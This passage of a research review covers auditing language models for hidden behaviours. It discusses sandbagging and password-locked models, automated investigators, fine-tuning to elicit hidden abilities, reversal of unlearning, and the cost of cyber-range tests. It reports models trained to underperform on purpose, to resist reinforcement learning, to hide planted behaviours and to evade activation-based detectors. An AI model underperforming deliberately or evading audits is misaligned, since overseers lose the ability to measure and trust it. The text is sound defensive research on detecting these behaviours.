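| Maple | Benign, sometimes switches language | 91% (wrong) | 49% (right) |
| Yew | Benign small model, padded to look larger | 95% (wrong) | 95% (wrong) |

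The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second, while coin tosses would get two and a half right on average. After the first phase, the team wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two sandbaggers. The team's reported probabilities are likely more extreme than its real beliefs, because the rules rewarded confident answers.

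The blue team held the weights but based most of its first-phase decisions on transcripts and prompting, which an auditor with only API access could also have used. Cedar made the same sort of mistakes as a real weaker model, so its transcripts contained nothing suspicious. Changing the prompt raised Cedar's scores less than Yew's or the benign reference model's. The blue team never found a principled way to tell suspicious gains from ordinary ones.

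Yew was a copy of the reference model with extra layers that did nothing. The blue team expected a model of its apparent size to be more capable, so they wrongly concluded that it was hiding capabilities.

The deception probes, which do require the weights, did better. Cedar scored high on many of the tests, more consistently than any other model. But the blue team did not trust the probes enough to act on these scores. The verbal habits of Baobab and Oak also set off the probes, and the team could see this happening but could not correct for it. Maple's scores looked high compared with a small set of ordinary conversations, but not with a larger and more varied set. The probes didn't work at all on Oak, whose scores did not rise when the team instructed it to sandbag.

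The red team was largely responsible for the difficulty. In an earlier trial game with simpler models, a blue team with only 40 person-hours caught one of two sandbaggers, became moderately suspicious of the other, and accused none of the benign models. The benign models in that game had no misleading habits, and one of the sandbaggers sometimes made obviously deliberate mistakes.

The blue team was not allowed to work out which published models the five came from, which probably made the game harder than some real audits. Outside the game, an auditor with the weights could run a provenance test such as Bin Adil and Aamir's. If the test traced Cedar to Llama 3.3, the auditor could compare the two models' scores. The test might also have shown that Yew was a padded copy of a model the team already had.

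### Removing sandbagging and detecting it

In the second phase, the blue team's main method was to fine-tune a model on one correct solution to one problem from a test, written by Claude, a stronger model. The team trained on this example many times, measured the test score at several stages and kept the best result.

This raised Cedar's scores above those it reached with the password, and the gains were largest on the tests where it had been holding back the most. The blue team ran out of time before trying the method on the hacking puzzles, the only test on which Oak was sandbagging. When Taylor and colleagues tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points. A single demonstration restored full performance in both sandbagging models, but the researchers who tried it on Oak already knew that Oak was sandbagging.

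The method was worse at showing which models had been sandbagging. One demonstration raised Baobab's score on science questions by 10 points, and the benign reference model's score on some reasoning tasks by the same amount. In tic-tac-toe, most models reached nearly 100%. The opponent always responded the same way, so a model could win by repeating the demonstrated moves. The password raised Oak's score on the hacking puzzles by only 13 points, so the 35-point gain probably overstates how much Oak was hiding. Keeping the best of several results also inflates the gain for any model, because the model will score well by luck at some stages of training.

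False alarms matter much more when an auditor wants to accuse a developer of concealing an ability than when the question is whether the model can help someone break into a computer network. To answer the second question, the auditor needs the highest score they can legitimately obtain, whether the earlier score was low because of sandbagging or poor prompting. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging, without waiting for a reliable way to detect it. The demonstration must not give away the answers to the rest of the test, as it did in tic-tac-toe.

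An auditor with little compute can train even Kimi K3 on a single example by using a LoRA adapter. Rerunning the test after each stage of training may well take more compute than the training itself.

The auditor also has to train on the right test. A demonstration of a science question raised Cedar's score on hacking puzzles by 17 points, but demonstrations from other tests barely changed Oak's hacking score, so the blue team wrongly cleared Oak. Some work, such as open-ended research, has no agreed correct solution to demonstrate. Training models to stop refusing harmful requests had exposed hidden abilities in earlier studies, but it did not raise either sandbagger's scores.

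A model with a password may also be easier to unlock than one that sandbags in pursuit of its own goals. The latter might perform well whenever it detected signs of training and underperform again afterwards, a possibility the game did not test.

### An automated investigator

Human auditing games are hard to repeat because the players remember the answer. Taylor and colleagues had ten models in total and one blue team per game, too few to estimate a detection rate. AuditBench replaces the human auditors with a language model, which can start each audit with no memory of earlier ones.

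The benchmark has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 behaviours. The behaviours include flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it and on invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using a weaker and a stronger method.

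The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could set the audited model's general instructions and talk to it, and in most set-ups it had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it had to submit ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits of each model in each set-up, for a total of 896 audits per set-up.

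| Investigator's tools | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and batches of text completions | 58.0% |
| Chat and batches of generated user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and batches of replies with a prescribed opening | 51.6% |
| Chat and any one of these three tools without the batches | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the tools that read or alter activations did as well as the three batch tools. On models trained on documents and only weakly trained not to confess, the five activation tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models trained on demonstrations, and they lowered the rate by three to four points on models with the stronger training against confession. Steering towards honesty hurt results because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and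 the investigator wasted effort investigating them.

Activation tools can still make particular behaviours much easier to find than with chat alone. One model expresses scepticism about AI regulation only when the conversation turns to specific legislation. In one version, the investigator found this in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. Two of the batch tools did slightly better, with 15. Sparse autoencoders and activation oracles must be trained before an auditor can use them, and Taylor and colleagues' blue team didn't use sparse autoencoders because training one for each model would have taken too long.

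In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) have since added a tool that changes the audited model. They trained a single LoRA adapter on about 600 fine-tuned models with known behaviours to make each model describe its own behaviour when asked. The investigator succeeded 59% of the time when the adapter was attached to the AuditBench models, which were not used to train it. The success rate was 53% with the next-best tool in their comparison and 44% with the best activation tool. These comparison figures differ from those in the current version of AuditBench, so the 59% does not show that the adapter is better than batches of text completions.

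Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on models from both human games. A replica of Marks and colleagues' model has 52 habits that exploit reward models. Its answers to 100 general questions disclosed 2 of these habits without the adapter and 16 with it, but never stated the objective that connects them. The adapter produced claims of sandbagging in 33% of answers when attached to Taylor and colleagues' two sandbagging models, and in 16% when attached to similar models that do not sandbag. It did not produce a correct description of what either sandbagging model was doing.

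The adapter has a high false-alarm rate and often attributes behaviours from its training examples to models that lack them. It works best for behaviours added to the base model later, which it reported in 22% and 26% of answers in two tests, compared with 8% and 10% for behaviours that were already part of the base model. Attaching a finished adapter takes almost no compute, but a low-compute auditor would probably need someone else to make it, since fine-tuning 600 versions of a model like Kimi K3 takes a great deal of compute.

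### Control over the raw prompt

Sheshadri and colleagues class the three batch tools as black-box because they only feed in text and read text out, but most chat services restrict the kind of input these tools use. A chat model receives the whole conversation as one row of tokens, with special markers showing where each speaker's turn begins. The service normally inserts the markers, and the user supplies only the messages. An auditor with the weights can write the entire row, including the markers.

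*Prefilling* means writing the first words of the model's reply and letting the model continue. In *user sampling*, the auditor ends the prompt with the marker for a user's turn, so the model writes what a user might say next. *Text completion* leaves out the markers, and the model continues a piece of text. These methods can get around training against confession, because that training mostly affects what the model says when it replies as an assistant. For instance, the model that is always positive towards Anthropic's staff invented users who said they worked there. This clue helped the investigator find the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another, whereas it rarely found the behaviour with chat alone.

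Auditors with only API access can no longer count on these methods. According to Anthropic's API reference, prefilling (ending a request with the beginning of the model's reply) returns an error if the model does not support it. The software company Agno notes in *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) that Claude 4.6 and all later models do not support prefilling, even through other companies' cloud services. Anthropic's API also requires every input message to have a role, such as user or assistant, which leaves no obvious way to request plain text completion or a user's next message.

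Control over the prompt alone did not help the investigator. When the investigator had to write its own inputs, it never used text completion in two-thirds of the audits where that was available, and it often prefilled replies with words the model would probably have written anyway. It did better when a second language model wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time and the investigator received all the results. A more capable investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5 might need less of this help.

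The comparison also leaves some doubt about how much of the gain comes from the raw prompt. None of the 13 set-ups gave the investigator batches of ordinary chat messages written in the same way, which an API-only auditor could easily produce. The closest set-up supplied summaries from Petri, an automated tool that holds many test conversations. The investigator succeeded 30.9% of the time with these summaries, less often than with chat alone, but Petri used standard scenarios that cover few of the planted behaviours.

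An auditor with little compute could do all of this. The batch tools limit each answer to 128 tokens, so a batch of 100 answers contains at most 12,800 tokens. Kimi K3 would generate that many in under two minutes at the speed vLLM measured for a single user.

### Planted flaws and flaws that arise in training

All of these tests use model organisms, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours also helps with naturally occurring ones. Even among planted behaviours, the AuditBench results depend heavily on how the researchers planted them. Audits using batches of text completions succeeded 86.6% and 82.6% of the time on the two groups of models trained on documents. The success rate across all models was 58.0%, so the average for models trained on demonstrations must have been only about 31%. A model trained on documents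 about its own behaviour may well produce similar text when it completes plain text. For models trained on demonstrations and strongly trained not to confess, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Szablewski and colleagues examined this dependence. They planted three harmless behaviours in models with about a billion parameters: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used up to seven training methods for each behaviour and adjusted the training so that the models showed it about equally often. An investigator that did not know the behaviour then tried to identify it from an activation oracle's descriptions.

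The investigator was right 41% of the time on average, but only 11% of the time when the researchers had worked the behaviour into the data for one of the model's normal training stages. That method is the closest of the seven to how a flaw might arise by accident. The investigator was right 16% of the time when a clean model had been trained on the answers of a model that already had the behaviour. The best results generally came from comparing activations with those of a reference model, which an auditor of a new closed model may not have.

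Planting a behaviour can also damage a model in ways that affect the audit. Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models more strongly against confession, then found that a mistake in the training data had taught many of them to continue past the end of their replies and write the user's next message. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, looked for such damage systematically. In one published set of model organisms, conversational quality had fallen to 86% of the original model's. They also made 163 models with planted medical biases and had an automated investigator audit them. For a bias towards giving Asian patients low doses, activations revealed more about the bias in models that had kept more of their medical knowledge, but for a bias towards diagnosing women with rheumatoid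 arthritis, they revealed less in models that had kept more of their conversational ability. An auditor therefore cannot correct for the damage just by assuming that real flaws are harder to find.

Taylor and colleagues also see reasons why sandbagging that a model develops on its own could be easier or harder to detect than planted sandbagging. Their red team directly trained the models to underperform, so the models did not need to reason about it. A model that began sandbagging on its own might have to work out when and how to do so, and its written reasoning could reveal the sandbagging. But it might also adapt to the auditor's attempts to bring out its abilities, which Cedar and Oak could not do.

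The failures in these games are easier to apply to real audits than the successes. A developer who wanted to hide an ability could train a model much as the red team trained Cedar, so Cedar shows that careful reading and prompting do not always expose sandbagging. This holds even if sandbagging that arises naturally looks different.

Even with a single tool, success rates vary a great deal with how the behaviour was planted. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour. The auditor uses batches of text completions and can recognise a correct guess among the investigator's ten. If all ten are wrong, the probability falls to about 1.5% if any hidden behaviour would have been planted using documents, with the weaker training against confession, but only to about 7% if it would have been planted using demonstrations. AuditBench has no models without planted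 behaviours, so it can't be used to estimate how often this procedure would lead an auditor to conclude that a model has a hidden behaviour when it has none.

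## Experiments with inexpensive fine-tuning

A short fine-tune can show that a model has an ability it did not display when prompted. The auditor scores the model on a set of problems, trains it on a few correct solutions to other problems of the same kind, and scores it again. Suppose the score on programming problems rises from 20% to 65% after training on ten solutions. Ten examples are far too few to teach a model to program, so it must have had the ability already. In the sandbagging game, training on a single demonstration was enough to reveal the hidden abilities of both sandbaggers.

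This argument fails if the training taught the model the skill. The auditor can guard against that by keeping the test problems out of the training data and by giving the same training to a model known to lack the skill. If that model improves as much, the skill came from the training. For an open-weight model, it may not matter whether the skill was already there, because anyone who wants to misuse the model can pay for the same training.

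The score after training is a lower bound on the model's ability. A model that solves 65% of the problems after one fine-tune might solve 80% after a longer one, or with better examples or a search engine. A fine-tune that leaves the score unchanged shows only that one training run did not work, so it does not set an upper bound.

### What a short fine-tune costs

Fine-tuning a model for five passes over 1,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each processes five million tokens. With a LoRA adapter, each token takes about six operations per active parameter. Two are for the forward pass, two for carrying the gradients back through the frozen weights, and two for recomputing activations, which training programs often discard to save memory.

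The table applies this to a 70-billion-parameter model and to Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot AI model. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token, according to LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025).

| | 70-billion-parameter model | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the weights | 140 GB | 0.5 to 1 TB, depending on the format |
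| Rented processors | 4 H100s, $16 an hour | 8 B300s, $75 an hour |
| Operations | 2.1 × 10¹⁸ | 9.6 × 10¹⁷ |
| Training time at a tenth of rated speed | 1.5 hours | 9 minutes |
| Rent for that time | $23 | $11 |
| Rent for a whole day | $376 | $1,790 |
| Hosted service | about $53 | $24 |

The nine-minute estimate is optimistic, because models with many experts are hard to train efficiently. Loading the model, fixing errors and running the tests also take time, so a day's rent is a more realistic budget.

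The hosted prices are for Tinker, a Thinking Machines service that trains a LoRA adapter on the customer's examples and charges by the token. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026), a post on the blog of the processor-rental company Beam, lists a mid-July 2026 price of $4.84 per million training tokens for Kimi K2.6, a later version of Kimi K2. This is not much more than the $4.10 for a model with 27 billion parameters and no experts, because Tinker's prices depend on active parameters, as Thinking Machines' *Model Lineup* explains. Huynh lists no 70-billion-parameter model, so the $53 in the table assumes that the price would rise in proportion to size.

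Testing a fine-tuned model can cost more than training it. Generating a million tokens with Kimi K2.6 costs $5.49, which covers a test of 500 answers at 2,000 tokens each. An auditor who repeats the test at ten stages of training pays about $55, more than twice the price of the training.

A hosted service trains only the models on its own list, so an auditor cannot use one to train a confidential model lent by a company. Keeping most of the weights in a computer's ordinary memory is cheaper than renting large processors. KTransformers, a free program that does this, can train a LoRA adapter for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 with 70 gigabytes of graphics memory and 1.3 terabytes of ordinary memory. If ordinary memory use grows in proportion to model size, a trillion-parameter model would need about 1.9 terabytes. LoRA training is also possible on Kimi K3. LMSYS (2026) raised the model's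 score on a mathematics competition from 43.3% to 76.7% in a 12-hour run, and Fireworks AI's *Kimi K3 on Fireworks* advertises hosted training.

### Password-locked models

To test how reliably fine-tuning brings out hidden abilities, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they know. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) made such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. A *password-locked model* imitates a much weaker model unless the prompt contains a password, as Taylor and colleagues' sandbaggers later did. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned the locked models without the password and measured how much of the gap between locked and unlocked performance they recovered.

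The locked models had about 7 billion parameters, and on most tasks they imitated a 1-billion-parameter model. The tasks were 3,837 programming problems, 12,500 mathematics problems, 15,439 multiple-choice questions and 3,726 pieces of faulty code for the model to criticise. The researchers kept a fifth of the problems for the final test and ran each experiment three times.

On tasks with long answers, one good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice tasks needed a few hundred demonstrations, probably because a one-letter answer contains little information and is easy to memorise. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others, even when each area had its own password. But demonstrations from a field in which the model had not been underperforming did little to restore performance in other fields. The blue team's failure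 with Oak fits this pattern.

The quality of the demonstrations limited how much performance fine-tuning recovered. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes, the locked models improved but often stayed well below their real level, however many demonstrations the researchers used. Auditors may therefore underestimate a model's ability on problems they cannot solve themselves.

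An auditor who can recognise good answers but not write them can use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates attempts and trains on the successful ones. Greenblatt and colleagues recovered most of the locked model's programming ability this way. The method worked much less well for mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a model that was very bad at the subject and so rarely produced a correct solution to reward.

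The locks may have been easy to remove because they had been installed by fine-tuning. To test this, the researchers trained very small, 18-million-parameter models that were locked from the start. Fine-tuning still unlocked these models, but it took two to four times as many examples. The researchers did not try to simulate a developer who deliberately protects a hidden ability against fine-tuning.

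*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared a wider range of methods on multiple-choice questions and programming. The password-locked models released with it include versions of Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. According to the summary in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could both bring out the hidden multiple-choice answers, but only fine-tuning worked for programming, and steering failed on both tasks. Hofstätter and colleagues also built a harder version of the models by adding *circuit-breaking*, training that diverts a model's activations when the password is missing.

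### Larger models and models that resist

Le and colleagues repeated the multiple-choice experiment on eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Fine-tuning recovered an average of 90% to 103% of the hidden performance, depending on the model. A figure above 100% means that the fine-tuned model did better than the locked one with its password. The largest model was no harder to unlock than the others. If we treat the eleven models as independent cases, these results are consistent with fine-tuning failing on up to 24% of such locks.

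They also found a way to unlock the models without training. If h is an activation vector and v is a direction of length 1 that separates honest answers from sandbagged ones, they replace h with

h − (h·v)v + tv,

where t is the average component along v when the model answers honestly. Doing this in five well-chosen layers recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance. It needs only forward passes, which would suit a low-compute auditor with a very large model. But Le and colleagues got v and t from runs with the password, and in a test that made no use of it, recovery fell to about 28%. The direction also depends on how the model came to sandbag, so an auditor cannot borrow it from a model that someone trained differently.

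Circuit-breaking defeated both methods. The ability was intact in Le and colleagues' circuit-broken model, which scored within four percentage points of the original when given the password. Fine-tuning without the password recovered no more than 19% of that ability. An auditor who relied on the same fine-tuning would have wrongly concluded that the model was weak.

The measured recovery also depended on how they scored the answers. On a circuit-broken model from *The Elicitation Game*, their direct change to the activations seemed to recover 89% of the performance when they scored only the answer letter. The model's text was often incoherent, and the figure fell to 35% when they required coherent answers.

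In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models with 14 billion parameters to resist reinforcement learning. A model can do this by never attempting a good solution, which leaves nothing to reward. One of their models wrote faulty programs whenever the code mentioned a tool that the UK AI Security Institute uses for safety tests. It passed about 20% of test cases when the tool was mentioned and 65% otherwise. Reinforcement learning did not close this gap, but fine-tuning on correct programs did in about 100 steps. In a similar experiment with biology questions, ten steps of fine-tuning raised accuracy from 80% to 98%.

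The researchers got the correct programs by generating programs with a smaller model, which had 4 billion parameters, and filtering out the poor ones. This helps with the problem of weak demonstrations, at least when the auditor can check answers and a weaker model sometimes gets them right. Jang and colleagues treat the experiment as a basic check, because auditors may have no correct solutions for the abilities that worry them most. In the biology experiment, half the training examples also contained the tag that made the model underperform, and an auditor might not know that tag.

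### Does tampering predict the worst that prompts can do?

Fine-tuning a copy of a hosted model may help auditors learn what users could get out of it, even though nobody outside the company can change the hosted model's weights. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper and colleagues compared prompting attacks with tampering attacks, which alter a model's weights or activations. They made or collected 65 versions of Llama 3 8B that had gone through *unlearning*, training meant to remove particular knowledge, in this case biology that could help someone make a weapon. They tried five prompting attacks and six kinds of tampering attack on each version.

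The original model answered 70% of the multiple-choice questions on this subject correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. The best version from each of the eight unlearning methods scored between 24% and 32%. The most effective prompting attack raised these scores to between 27% and 39%. Tampering raised seven of the eight to between 57% and 71%.

The better of two fine-tuning methods did at least as well as the best prompting attack on 64 of the 65 versions. The UK AI Security Institute then tried prompting attacks that it had kept secret from most of the team, and fine-tuning matched or beat them on 60 of the 65. A fine-tuned score is therefore usually at least as high as what prompting could achieve. Le and colleagues call such scores upper bounds, but the five exceptions show that prompting can sometimes exceed them. The same score is only a lower bound on what someone with the weights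 could achieve.

Tampering was somewhat less useful for predicting how well the best prompting attack would work. Che and colleagues found that adding tampering results to a prediction based on other prompting attacks raised its correlation with the actual outcome from 0.77 to 0.83. In a smaller experiment on nine models, most of them trained to refuse harmful requests, fine-tuning again tended to be stronger than prompting, but nine models were too few to establish a reliable correlation. All the models in both experiments were versions of the same 8-billion-parameter model. The tampering took fewer forward and backward passes than the leading prompting attacks, so a low-compute auditor has little reason to leave it out.

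### Testing a claim that knowledge was removed

Che and colleagues' results cast doubt on developers' claims to have removed knowledge from a model. For every unlearning method that left the model generally usable, at most 16 training steps on at most 128 examples raised scores on the supposedly removed knowledge by more than 30 percentage points. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised them by more than 25 points. The one method that mostly withstood fine-tuning produced a model that could barely hold a conversation, so an auditor who finds a resistant model should check that it is still usable.

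One of the methods they reversed was the same kind of circuit-breaking that had withstood Le and colleagues' fine-tuning. The two experiments differ in several ways, including what was hidden in the model, but together they suggest that the failure had more to do with one training procedure than with circuit-breaking in general.

If fine-tuning restores knowledge that a developer claims to have removed, it refutes the claim only if the auditor's examples did not supply that knowledge. Auditors can easily avoid this problem by training on unrelated material. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) shows that harmless data can bring back supposedly forgotten content, and *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) cites studies that recovered such content with a little training on text from other fields. The ideal comparison is with a model trained from scratch without the forgotten material, which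 should not recover it from harmless data, but hardly any auditor with little compute could train one.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses a control that takes less compute. After a model has unlearned a set of facts, the researchers retrain it on 80% of them and test it on the other 20%. If the facts are unrelated, learning most of them does not reveal the rest, so a higher score on the other 20% suggests that the knowledge was still in the model. The researchers retrain for up to 100 passes through the facts and report the highest score, averaged over nearby stages to reduce the effect of luck.

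Many published tests are much weaker than this. *BLADE* (2026) trains on the forgotten material only once, and even that weakens the results of its own unlearning method. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) trains on 50 documents for about 65 steps. The paper notes that a stronger attack would recover more from every model, and uses the test only to rank unlearning methods. *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that accuracy rose only from 29.3% to 30.6% after retraining on a fifth of the forgotten data. This is evidence that the knowledge does not return easily, but the paper also found that more retraining data recovered more of it.

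A reasonable minimum before an auditor treats a failure as evidence would be several hundred examples and 500 steps, repeated with different data and training settings. Sixteen steps are enough to catch the weakest unlearning, but Jang and colleagues needed about 100 steps for their most strongly locked model, and Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred examples for multiple-choice questions. At 16 examples of 500 tokens per step, one 500-step run uses 4 million tokens and costs about $19 on Tinker for Kimi K2.6. A dozen runs cost about $230, not including testing.

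The auditor should also try the procedure on a copy of the model in which someone has deliberately hidden a comparable ability. If the procedure doesn't recover that ability, its failure on the real model is very weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. If it does, the auditor can say that the real model's knowledge does not come back under training of that strength, but not that it is gone.

Auditors can look for warning signs in a model's activations before doing any fine-tuning. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) measures how much of the material a model was meant to forget remains identifiable in its internals. In models with up to 7 billion parameters, attacks were more successful when more of this material remained.

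### Testing whether safeguards survive fine-tuning

Some developers of open-weight models claim that their safeguards withstand fine-tuning. Taken literally, this is an absence claim, because it means that no fine-tune anyone could run would remove the safeguards. *TamperBench* (2026), a common set of tests for such defences, reports that researchers have proposed dozens of them. It measures both whether the altered model complies with harmful requests and whether it remains capable, since a model that complies but writes nonsense poses little threat.

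Some defences slow fine-tuning without preventing it. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) describes a way to alter a model's weights so that further training of any kind goes more slowly. In one comparison, an ordinary model matched the locked version's best result with about a third as much training text at 0.6 billion parameters, and about half as much at 8 billion. The locked models never quite caught up. The comparison measured how well the models learned to predict text, so it doesn't show whether they became more harmful.

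If the fine-tune on Kimi K2.6 costs $24, a defence that doubles the amount of training needed adds only $24 to an attacker's costs. An auditor who stops after a fixed number of steps might still mistake the slower learning for resistance. Developers could make a more testable claim by stating how much training their safeguards withstand. A low-compute auditor could then look for a counterexample within that limit, but could not rule out a successful attack by someone with a larger budget.

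### Training a copy to reveal what the suspect hides

All of these tests require the auditor to have a particular ability or safeguard in mind. The exception is Haselhorst and colleagues' activation-matched fine-tuning, which trains a clean public model to imitate the suspect's activations. For each training prompt, it reduces

Σ ‖r − s‖²,

where r and s are the two models' activations at the last token of the prompt, and the sum runs over the layers. To rank new prompts, the auditor adds up 1 − cos(r, s) over the layers, which gives a higher score the more the activations differ in direction.

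Haselhorst and colleagues tested twelve suspect models, eight of which had backdoors. They scored each ranking of prompt groups from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the groups most relevant to the hidden behaviour came first. Rankings for the backdoored models scored between 0.40 and 0.85, while random rankings averaged between 0.16 and 0.31. The method also ranked the one relevant group first for a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests, but this is weaker evidence because the model's extra training had concentrated on that kind of prompt. For political censorship in a DeepSeek model, no relevant group reached the top ten.

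An attacker who knows about the method can train the suspect model to keep its activations close to the public model's. In the Harry Potter example, this moved the telltale group from first place to between 9th and 86th out of 518, but the backdoor then responded to at most 48% of its triggers. The version that responded to 48% had its telltale group in 31st place. An attacker might well accept that trade, although Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that an attacker cannot hide the signal without sacrificing the behaviour.

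The method ranks groups for any model, including a clean one, so the auditor has to investigate the top groups by hand to find out whether they are meaningful. It also needs more compute than the other experiments in this section because it trains a whole model instead of an adapter.

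## What larger compute budgets add

An auditor with little compute can usually run enough samples when each test is a single question. Tests of *agents*, models that run commands and use the results to choose the next step, can take hours each. The auditor has to set a token budget, which limits how much text the agent may read and write before the test stops. A model that fails with a small budget may succeed with a larger one.

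### Success on long tasks depends on the token budget

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking ability on *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks that an agent has to break into. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. The model was still making progress when it reached the limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability* adds that no model completed this range with fewer than 30 million tokens, so an auditor who stopped every run at 10 million would have reported that no model could complete it.

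AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports the same pattern on shorter hacking puzzles. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount, and models solved about 8% of the puzzles only when the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. AISI also estimates that the best recent models have an 80% success rate on tasks that take a human about 2 hours when the budget is 2.5 million tokens, and about 14 hours when it is 50 million. A claim that a model cannot reliably do a hacking job that takes an expert a full working day would therefore hold up at the smaller budget and fail at the larger one.

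An agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that would take a person a minute, millions for an hour's work, and billions for a week's work. A fixed compute budget therefore rules out the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most for safety.

Larger budgets help much less on some other kinds of task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks. The table shows how much the average score rose from the usual budget, or the top of the usual range, to the largest budget they tried.

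| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

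The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because their usual budgets are already large. HealthBench is better evidence that extra tokens can be useless, because a budget 600 times as large added almost nothing. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain, since McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 problems and the gain varied a lot between models.

The models could also submit many answers, and in half the runs they were told whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. Such feedback is realistic for hacking, because an attacker can see whether an attack worked, but someone who asks a hard factual question usually cannot check the answer so easily.

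An auditor can estimate whether a larger budget would help by plotting success against the number of tokens used. If success is still rising at the limit, the score is only a lower bound. If it has levelled off, more tokens probably would not help much. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds such a plateau for models from every release period it examines. But McFadyen and colleagues warn that a limit on the number of steps, or poor handling of long conversations, can also produce a plateau. The auditor should rule out these causes before treating a flat curve as evidence about the model.

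### What 300 failures cost

In December 2026 AISI published results for Zero Energy, its hardest range so far, which has stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429.

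One successful run is enough to prove that a model can do this, and the cheapest known one cost about $50. Twelve successes in a row, at a cost of roughly $2,000, also show that GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate under these conditions is probably at least 78%. A model with a lower rate would succeed twelve times in a row less than 5% of the time.

Showing that a model almost never succeeds costs far more. To support a claim that a model breaks into Zero Energy in fewer than 1% of attempts, the auditor needs about 300 runs without a success, by the 3/n bound. Those runs cost $50,400 at $168 each, or $128,700 at GPT-6 Astra's $429. These totals are rough because the prices are medians for successful runs, and a failing agent may continue until it has used its whole budget.

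An auditor who holds the weights of an open model can rent a server instead. If Kimi K3 took as long per run as GPT-6.2 Astra, 300 runs would take 4,620 hours. Running them one after another on one B300 server at $75 an hour would take more than six months and cost about $350,000. If the server could handle 16 runs at once without slowing down, they would take 12 days and cost about $22,000. A well-funded low-compute audit could manage this for one network and one way of prompting the model, but not for twenty networks.

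Shorter agent tests are cheaper. On AISI's puzzles, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60. At that average, 300 runs per puzzle would cost $3,000 for one puzzle and $213,000 for all 71 in McFadyen and colleagues' study.

AISI usually runs each test five or ten times. Ten failures in ten attempts are still consistent with a success rate of up to 26%. Such small samples also make it hard to compare models. In later tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version. Two equally capable models would differ by at least this much about 37% of the time. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a second range that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts, which is more convincing evidence of progress.

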